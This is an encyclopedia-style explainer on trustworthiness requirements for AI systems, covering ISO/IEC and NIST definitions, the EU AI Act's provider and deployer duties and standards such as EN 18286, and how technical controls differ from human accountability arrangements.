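# Trustworthiness requirements for AI systems: technical controls and human accountability

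## What is a trustworthiness requirement?

A trustworthiness requirement is a demand in a law, a technical standard or a voluntary framework that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, must satisfy to count as trustworthy. Many of these requirements call for the system to give accurate results, cope with unusual inputs, resist attack and treat groups of people fairly. Others call for people to oversee the system, keep its records and answer for the harm it does. Governments and international bodies began to write such requirements in earnest around 2019, mostly as ethical guidelines. Standards followed, and in 2024 the European Union (EU) made many of the requirements binding law with its AI Act.

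### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that gives the person good reason to trust it. Either can change without the other. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which how much users trusted an AI was predicted by their expertise and personality, which are facts about the users and not the AI. *AI and Ethics* (2021) describes how people may doubt a sound system or trust a poor one too much. A requirement aimed at trust would therefore reward a company for winning trust with a friendlier interface, even if it didn't change the model.

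The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The definition appears in their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), cited in the field as ISO/IEC 22989. An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two organizations' joint committee on information technology, distilled a common definition from an inventory of work on trustworthiness. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* reproduces the vocabulary's definition and its notes. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) uses nearly the same words for systems in general, and the European edition of the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*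 (2023), adopts the international text unchanged.

"Stakeholders" include people who never chose the system, such as patients ranked by a hospital's triage software. "Verifiable" means that someone must be able to check that the system behaves well. "Expectations" is the weak word, because people can expect too much or too little, and a vendor could verifiably meet very low expectations. A safer reading is that trustworthiness is the degree to which someone can show that a system meets the justified expectations of those who rely on it or are affected by it. According to the notes, the characteristics that matter vary with the sector, product, data and technology, and the word can describe organisations as well as products.

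Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), reliability means continued correct operation over time under expected conditions, while trustworthiness also includes transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight. A credit-scoring model might predict defaults consistently for years and still give rejected applicants no reason they could contest.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, divides trustworthiness into a profile and a level. He builds on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. A system's "trustworthiness profile" is the set of commitments that define what counts as working properly in a given use, such as accuracy over time, safeguards against bias and some form of explanation. Its "trustworthiness level"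 is how far it meets them at a given moment. In his example, a company retrains a hospital triage model on new patient data after an outbreak of respiratory disease, and also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The retraining probably reflects a fall in the level, while the additions change the profile. On this account, a trustworthiness requirement is one of the commitments in the profile, and people find out the level through tests and monitoring. Ferrario also reduces the level to a single measure, which is more debatable because somebody then has to decide how much lost accuracy a gain in fairness makes up for.

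### From principle to control

A principle states a value such as fairness, and a requirement turns that value into a demand on some kind of system or organisation. Standards, the next level down, are agreed documents on how to meet the demand or check that it has been met. Controls, the lowest level, are the measures that somebody puts in place.

*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) turns a principle into a requirement for an imagined hiring platform that screens job applications. In the specification, the principle of explainability becomes "Each model decision must be accompanied by a plain-language explanation", which a developer can implement and a tester can check. A matching control might be a component that writes the explanation and holds back any decision that lacks one. The example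 also assigns tasks to people, with a legal expert validating the documents and the human resources department defining the ranking logic.

Other entries in the example remain too general. The regulatory compliance entry is one sentence requiring the team to comply with the AI Act, so they have to go back to the law to work out what the system must do. The robustness entry requires the system to perform when its inputs are disturbed, but doesn't specify how large a disturbance it must handle or how much performance it may lose. The example is only an illustration in a short vision paper, so its details shouldn't be given much weight, but missing numbers are a common problem. Principles do not contain thresholds, so someone has to choose them, and that choice determines how demanding the requirement is.

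A document's force has little to do with how concrete it is. Voluntary guidance binds nobody. The best-known American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and organisations may use as much or as little of it as they like. A certifiable standard is also voluntary on its own, but an outside auditor can check an organisation against its requirements and issue a certificate, which customers can make a condition of doing business. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a set of requirements for an organisation's AI management system, so a certificate covers how the organisation runs its AI work, not the behaviour of a particular model. Many other standards contain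 nothing to certify; ISO/IEC 22989, for example, is a vocabulary. Binding law differs because a public authority can enforce it whether or not an organisation signed up.

Ethics guidelines usually come first, and standards follow. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes the guidelines as soft recommendations and standards as a further way to make them concrete. Some standards are specific to an industry, such as ISO 26262 on the functional safety of vehicles. This process takes time, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff noted that as of February there was no consensus standard for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step.

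### The lists

Three lists have shaped most later work. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. As Villamizar and colleagues report, the group asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes trustworthy AI as systems that respect human rights and are fair, transparent, explainable, robust, secure and safe. NIST published its list of seven characteristics in January 2023.

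| Subject | Expert Group (2019) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) | NIST (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Openness | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
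| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of the same principle as privacy | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | Part of the same principle as privacy | No item of its own |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No item of its own |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

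The Expert Group called its items "requirements", which is slightly misleading because they are voluntary, like the OECD's "principles" and NIST's "characteristics". The three lists largely overlap, but they differ in places. Human oversight comes first on the European list, while NIST mentions human intervention only briefly, mainly as one way to keep a system safe.

NIST's list is the only one of the three with a structure. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework that sets out the characteristics, a diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others. Validating a system means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. This comes first because software meant to find tumours is useless if it cannot find them, however well it protects privacy. "Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box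 beside all the other characteristics. Transparency does not guarantee that a system is secure or fair, but without it outsiders can hardly tell. NIST adds that accountability presupposes transparency.

The chapter also warns against addressing the characteristics one at a time, because they can conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which can affect fairness. NIST holds that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot determine how to resolve it, and it leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Two organisations can therefore both follow the framework and arrive at very different systems.

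AI ethics researchers have not shared NIST's priorities. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics and fairness conferences and counted which of the ISO characteristics they mentioned. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, robustness and security in four each, and reliability, which NIST puts at the base, in three. The choice of conferences explains some of this, since engineers who work on robustness mostly publish elsewhere. The counts still suggest that people who use the word "trustworthy" often mean different characteristics.

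NIST is revising its framework. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan does not name the framework's fairness characteristic, though of the characteristics, fairness is the closest to the topics it lists. A presentation by NIST (2026) on 27 March listed the revised framework under future work, and a notice above the online text describes the new version as in progress, so the 2023 text remains the one to consult. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency has also published a companion profile for generative AI, in July 2024, and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

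Since a US executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in its communications. The order leaves existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### Where the technical and organisational split comes from

The habit of sorting safeguards into technical ones and human ones is older than AI policy. It comes from computer security and data protection.

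NIST first published SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems, in 2005 and divided the controls into three classes. Management controls dealt with risk and planning. People carried out operational controls, such as staff training and incident response. The computer system's own hardware and software carried out technical controls, such as checking a password. The division was never clean. For example, NIST classed the "audit and accountability" family as technical because accountability there largely meant logs that tied each action to a user, but the technical class did not cover the people who had to read those logs or have the power to act on them. NIST dropped the three labels in its 2013 revision, though the catalogue is still in use. In January 2026, NIST published a draft outline of "control overlays" for AI, which are selections from the catalogue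 adapted to the use of AI systems.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that has applied since 2018, requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate technical and organisational measures". Its examples include encryption and regular testing of the measures. It does not sort the measures any further, and it does not let an organisation choose one kind and neglect the other. It also adds a duty that software cannot discharge, which is that the organisation that decides why and how to process the data is responsible for following the rules and must be able to demonstrate that it does.

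The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, lists 93 reference controls in four groups: 37 organisational, eight people, 14 physical and 34 technological. Only a little over a third of what security specialists call controls are therefore technology. The rest are things like policies, staff vetting and locked doors.

### The words for measures and for people

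ISO/IEC 22989 defines "control" as any purposeful action on or in a process to meet specified objectives, and in security practice a control can be a policy document. The term *technical control* is narrower and means a measure inside or around a system that limits, detects or records its behaviour, such as an access limit, a filter or a log. An *organisational measure* is a policy, role, procedure or training duty inside an organisation.

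"Accountability" has the same problem. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3 lists two very different definitions. A 2020 ISO/IEC technical report defines it as a property that makes an entity's actions traceable to that entity, which is roughly the older security meaning. ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as a relation in which one person or organisation answers to another for something, by particular means and according to particular criteria. Whether a machine can have accountability is disputed, but an *accountability arrangement* is a rule between people that requires an identified person or organisation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

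A *developer* is whoever builds an AI system. *Provider* is the AI Act's legal term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, so a firm can be a provider without having written any of the code. A *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority in professional activity. These terms vary between documents. ISO/IEC separates an "AI provider" from an "AI producer", and also uses "AI subject" for those affected by a system.

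In Ferrario's triage example, the company is the developer and provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the patients are the subjects. The company has sold licences for the system to twelve institutions in the country. The hospital's own engineers also modify the system through a programming interface, without the company's direct oversight. The company insists that it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians think it is a different one and want a full reassessment.

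## What do standards and laws require of developers and deployers?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider of an AI system and fewer on the deployer. A deployer, such as a hospital, that changes a system enough takes over the provider's duties. Most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include software for triaging emergency patients.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems with little or no risk. A system can count as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that an outside body must check before sale under product safety law. It can also count as high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The provider of an Annex III system can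 claim an exemption by arguing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents, but must write down its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

### The timetable

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III uses would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Secondary accounts give different dates for its adoption, probably because it passed in steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July, six days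 before the Annex III duties would have started.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain why the law was postponed. Technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems were all late, which made compliance more of a burden than expected. The bodies that write the standards therefore had some influence over when the law applies.

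The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027, for example, could stay outside the rules for years. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

Most of the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, along with a duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Omnibus softened that duty, so they now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

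Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending such use if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards. The recitals give refusal training, output filters and limits on use as examples. An image generator's technical controls can therefore affect whether a company may sell it in the EU.

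### What the provider must build and document

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system, meaning a continuous process, not a piece of software. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It then adopts measures against them, giving design changes priority over warnings to users. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable and, before release, test the AI system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk or the thresholds.

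Article 10 requires the data for training, validating and testing a model to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. For example, a provider that trained triage software on patients from one large city would have to ask whether the software suits a rural hospital. Providers must also account for where the data came from and how people labelled them, and look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination.

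Detecting bias often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that European law otherwise protects closely. A new Article 4a allows providers to process such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Union also extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category, but it does not require anyone to look for bias in those cases.

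Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It must contain enough information for an authority to assess whether the system complies, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Small firms may use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended that option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

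Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can later trace a malfunction or a risky situation. An international standard on such logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is in preparation. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that set out the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, its known limitations, and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. The instructions must also describe the arrangements for human oversight, which Article 14 requires the provider to design into the system.

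Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults and, for systems that keep learning after sale, preventing biased outputs from feeding back into later training. Cybersecurity includes protection against people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model. A system that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement if it meets certain conditions of that law.

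Like the ethical principles behind them, Articles 9 to 15 set no thresholds. They contain no accuracy figure for any kind of system, partly because one figure could not suit both exam marking and tumour detection. The provider makes the initial choice of thresholds, which the technical standards are supposed to guide.

### What the provider must organise

Article 17 sets requirements for the company rather than the system. The company must have a written quality management system with thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the law and procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. The last element is an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for the other twelve. Small providers may do this on a smaller scale, but must still be rigorous enough to keep their systems compliant.

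The provider's duties continue after the system is sold. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act called for a binding template for this plan, but the Omnibus instead requires the Commission to adopt guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If a serious incident occurs, the provider generally must report it to the authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

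### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

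An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, and a deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people must tell those people. But much of Article 26 depends on what the provider supplied. If the instructions for the triage software do not mention that it performs poorly for children, the hospital can follow them exactly and still put children at risk.

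Article 27 also requires the deployer to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups will be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then notify the authority of the results. If a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR already covers a point, the deployer may now refer to that assessment instead.

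The duty to carry out the assessment covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank applicants. This is a large gap, because hiring is one of the uses that the Act classifies as high-risk.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

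Under Article 25, a deployer or another company in the supply chain becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general chatbot to rank job applicants is an example of this last condition.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This test is narrower than the question on which the company and the clinicians disagree in the triage example. If the hospital's engineers made an unforeseen change that affects compliance, the hospital would replace the company as the provider of that specific system. If the company made the change, it would remain the provider but would have to repeat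 the conformity assessment.

A hospital in this position would need information that only the original provider has. The Omnibus specified that the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. Breaches can now lead to fines. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and a deployer who ignores it takes on every duty of a provider without a right to the original provider's help.

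The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, components or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, write those for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then bear the burden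 of proving otherwise. A provider that uses other methods must itself show that they are good enough.

The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. In its formal request to the two bodies, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering "standards or parts thereof", so a provider can rely on one standard for data and devise its own approach to cybersecurity. The main planned standards divide up the request's ten subjects as follows. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

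| Articles | Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| 10 | Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| 12–14 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| 17 and 72 | Quality management and post-market monitoring | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |

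CEN-CENELEC issued its risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), as a draft in May 2026. Its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. So for now, a provider can get the presumption of conformity for how it runs its organisation, but not for the accuracy, robustness or security of what it sells.

### Who checks the system

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, the provider assesses its own system. The provider checks that its quality management system, documentation and development process comply with the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the label these systems need for sale in the EU. No outside body has to examine the system before it goes on sale, though the authorities can investigate it later.

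The rule is stricter for biometric systems. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitutes that the Commission has adopted. Otherwise the system must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this purpose. Since the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are unfinished, a biometrics company could not assess its own system today. It may be able to by December 2027 if the drafts have become citable standards by then.

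For products such as medical devices, the procedure that product law already requires includes the check of the AI, so the same notified body can examine the device and its software together. The European Union has clarified that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Where product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product after applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery out of this group, so machinery law will govern AI in machines and most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly.

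Even specialists can get these conformity assessment routes wrong. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a webinar for the British standards and certification company BSI, says that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. This is not true of most Annex III providers, and deployers as such do not have to undergo a conformity assessment. BSI sells assessments, so its claims about who needs one are worth checking against Article 43.

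### EN 18286

EN 18286, the first of the standards to take legal effect, describes a quality management system that satisfies Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. It was on sale by the end of that month, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) appeared. Following the standard gave a presumption of conformity only from 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

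The clauses described here come from the October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and the final standard may word them differently. A later version, as listed in the BSI webinar, has the same three parts on management responsibility but additional clauses on product development and operation.

The draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes meeting customer expectations. Under the draft's definition, a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly has a quality problem even if the customers who bought it are satisfied.

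Top management has to set a quality policy, provide the necessary resources and ensure that the quality management system achieves its intended results. It must also give someone the responsibility and authority to keep the system in line with the standard and report on its performance. The draft defines top management as the people who direct the organisation at the highest level or, if the system covers only part of the organisation, the people who run that part. A large company could therefore meet these clauses within one business unit without involving its board.

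The provider must define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system covered, and document the roles. The draft's most precise sentence requires the provider to make "a specific role" accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk control measures. An auditor can then ask who approved releasing a triage model with a warning instead of redesigning it. The draft does not require whoever holds that role to be independent of the development team. It also does not explicitly grant the power to stop a release, although a right to approve measures implies some power to refuse.

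Companies often buy in data labelling, testing or even the whole model. The draft lets a provider outsource roles and responsibilities, but responsibility for ensuring that the outsourced work complies "remains with the provider". It also requires procedures for choosing and monitoring suppliers. An annex that matches the draft's clauses to articles of the Act does not list the outsourcing paragraph under Article 17, so following that paragraph would not by itself add to the presumption of conformity. This makes little practical difference, because under the Act a company remains the provider whatever its contracts with suppliers.

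EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's processes but no minimum performance for its system. The draft requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the provider chooses the limits. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedures and release hiring tools with very different error rates. Article 15 would still apply to both, but no cited standard specifies what error rates it allows. Under the draft's annex, the presumption of conformity covers risk management only if the provider's process also complies with Article 9, and the standard for meeting that article is unfinished.

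CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) tells consumers that the standard also addresses human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. For each of these subjects, the draft mostly requires the provider to have a process and lets it look to another standard for the substantive requirements. The process is useful because a company without one might have no record of which tests it ran or who accepted the results. But having the process isn't evidence that the system is accurate or secure.

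No court has yet ruled on whether the presumption of conformity can cover the quality management duty in Article 17 of the Act. Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems, which end at Article 15. The draft's annex nevertheless claims the presumption for Article 17, and the Omnibus's new wording on future standards is also based on the assumption that it can extend that far. The Commission evidently agrees.

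### ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies are already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023. The standard requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign roles. The organisation must assess and treat its AI risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, and carry out internal audits. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, system life cycles and supplier relations. The organisation selects the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others.

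Naderi and colleagues compared ISO/IEC 42001 with EN 18286 and found high overlap in the clauses on leadership, planning, staff and internal review, and the least overlap in the controls for individual products. ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents or dealing with authorities. Its monitoring clauses concern how the organisation performs, and an organisation can choose which of the data controls to apply. The comparison is BSI's own, and BSI offers certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it has an interest in presenting the older certificate as a good start. Even so, the two standards differ in purpose. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 whether it builds AI or only buys it, while EN 18286 is for providers and covers a defined set of systems that must comply with the Act.

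The European Commission says it requested a new standard, EN 18286, because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore brings no presumption of conformity with the Act, though it may save a provider some of the work on EN 18286.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The main duties of South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's. The Act's "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one and includes medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and the evaluation of students. A company that offers AI must check in advance whether its system falls into this category, and may ask the science ministry to confirm.

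For a high-impact system, the company must carry out a risk management plan, explain the system's results and main criteria as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep documents showing that it did so. These duties resemble Articles 9 to 14 of the EU Act but are far less detailed. The law is also weaker on basic rights, since companies need only make an effort to assess a system's impact on them. It covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services with it, so a firm that only uses a purchased system in-house may have no duties.

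The penalties are also much lighter than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. In the EU, a large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who writes the standards

Because the AI Act leaves so much unspecified, the standards committees make choices that affect people's rights, such as how a provider should decide whether a risk of discrimination is acceptable. Critics object that private bodies dominated by industry should not make these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Companies have much of the technical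 knowledge needed to write standards that engineers can apply. But the standards also affect their own work, which gives them a reason to prefer procedures over demanding thresholds.

Another complaint is that standards bodies restrict access by charging for most of their documents. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. It held that such standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

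The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked the European Commission how it reviews the AI standards and how transparent and inclusive the process is. The Commission replied that it starts the process with a request and reviews each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. According to its FAQ, its officials also attend the committee's meetings but don't take part in the drafting. Anyone with expertise can apply to join through a national standards body, and an EU-funded programme has paid more than 900 European experts over €7 million for work on digital standards. CEN and CENELEC point to ANEC, a European consumer organisation whose experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

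The Commission's review is the best of these answers, because it lets a public authority refuse to give a standard legal effect. It works well where the law is specific. But where the Act requires only that a risk be "acceptable", it is hard to see what would count as a mismatch between the standard and the Act, so the committee's choice will probably stand. Funding and open applications make it easier for outsiders to take part, but only the national standards bodies vote formally, so ANEC has no vote. An annex to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 recommends, but does not require, that providers consult the people whose rights a system could affect.

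## How does a technical control differ from an accountability arrangement?

Suppose an employer uses AI software to filter job applications. The filter selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A for interview (30%) and 30 of 150 from group B (20%). The *impact ratio* is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a selection method may put a group at a disadvantage.

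As a technical control, the employer could set the software to hold back any shortlist with a ratio below 0.8. As an accountability arrangement, it could also require the head of recruitment to explain the gap to the board, which could then withdraw the software or replace her. The EU's AI Act calls for both kinds of measure, and the draft of EN 18286 combines them by making a specific role accountable for approving risk controls. But the two work very differently, and a company that has one can easily believe it has the other.

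### The parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about accountability in the EU, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what they did. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the hiring example, the head of recruitment is the actor and the board is the forum.

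The definition excludes much of what companies call accountability. A quarterly report to the board about the filter is only reporting if the board can't do anything about it. A chart that lists the head of recruitment as "responsible for AI fairness" is only an organisational measure unless somebody can make her answer for the result. The forum can also be outside the company. A court or a regulator could question the same person about the same shortlist, and might well ask harder questions than the board.

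### Can a system be accountable?

Some lists of trustworthy characteristics imply that an AI system can itself be accountable. NIST's list includes "accountable and transparent" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, and one of the ISO/IEC definitions treats accountability as little more than the traceability of actions. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue, roughly the readiness of an official or organisation to answer to others, from accountability as a mechanism, the relationship between an actor and the forum it must answer to. The lists seem closer to the virtue. But even the virtue, as Bovens describes it, belongs to officials and organisations, so it is hard to attribute it to a triage model.

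The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because a modern language model can do some of what an actor does, such as explain an output and take follow-up questions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions. But people also give unfaithful accounts of their reasons, so this alone doesn't disqualify a machine.

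Consequences do not clearly distinguish an accountability arrangement from a technical control either. A company can retrain a model or switch it off, and if retraining improves the model's later behaviour, it has achieved much of what a sanction is for. Bovens's definition does not require consequences to be painful. However, somebody has to decide to retrain the model and pay for it, and if they decide against it, they have to explain why.

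Software cannot fill the actor's role mainly because it has no obligations. The AI Act places its duties on providers, deployers and other people or organisations, not on the system itself. A future law could perhaps place duties on the system, but it would also have to give the system something to lose, such as money to pay compensation. Otherwise the company would have passed its liability to something that nobody could usefully sue.

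An "accountable system" is best understood as one that people can account for, because it keeps records and they understand how it works. "Auditable" would be a better word. When "accountable" is used this loosely, a company can add a log and mark the accountability requirement as met, even though nobody has to answer for what the log contains.

### Five differences

| | Technical control | Accountability arrangement |
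|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The system's inputs, outputs, access or records | The conduct of people and organisations |
| When it acts | Usually before or during each use | Mostly afterwards, though people may anticipate it |
| Evidence that it works | Test results and records of what it blocked or missed | Cases in which someone had to answer and something followed |
| How it fails | Gaps, bypasses, and faults that repeat in every case | Unclear roles, a forum that knows or cares too little, trivial consequences |
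| Who can change it | Whoever can edit the software or its settings | Management, parties to a contract, lawmakers and courts |

A technical control works whether or not people agree with it. The hold on the shortlist still stops a recruiter who thinks the four-fifths guideline is nonsense. An accountability arrangement works only by giving people reasons to act, so its timing is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The board may ask its questions in June, but the head of recruitment checks the ratio in March because she expects them. If the board has never asked about the software, she has little reason to check.

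The kind of evidence also differs. An engineer can test the hold by feeding it a thousand made-up shortlists and counting the bad ones that get through, but there is no equivalent test of the board. A year without sanctions might mean that the recruiters did good work or that nobody checked. Minutes that record a difficult question, an answer and a change to the filter would be much better evidence, though only about one occasion.

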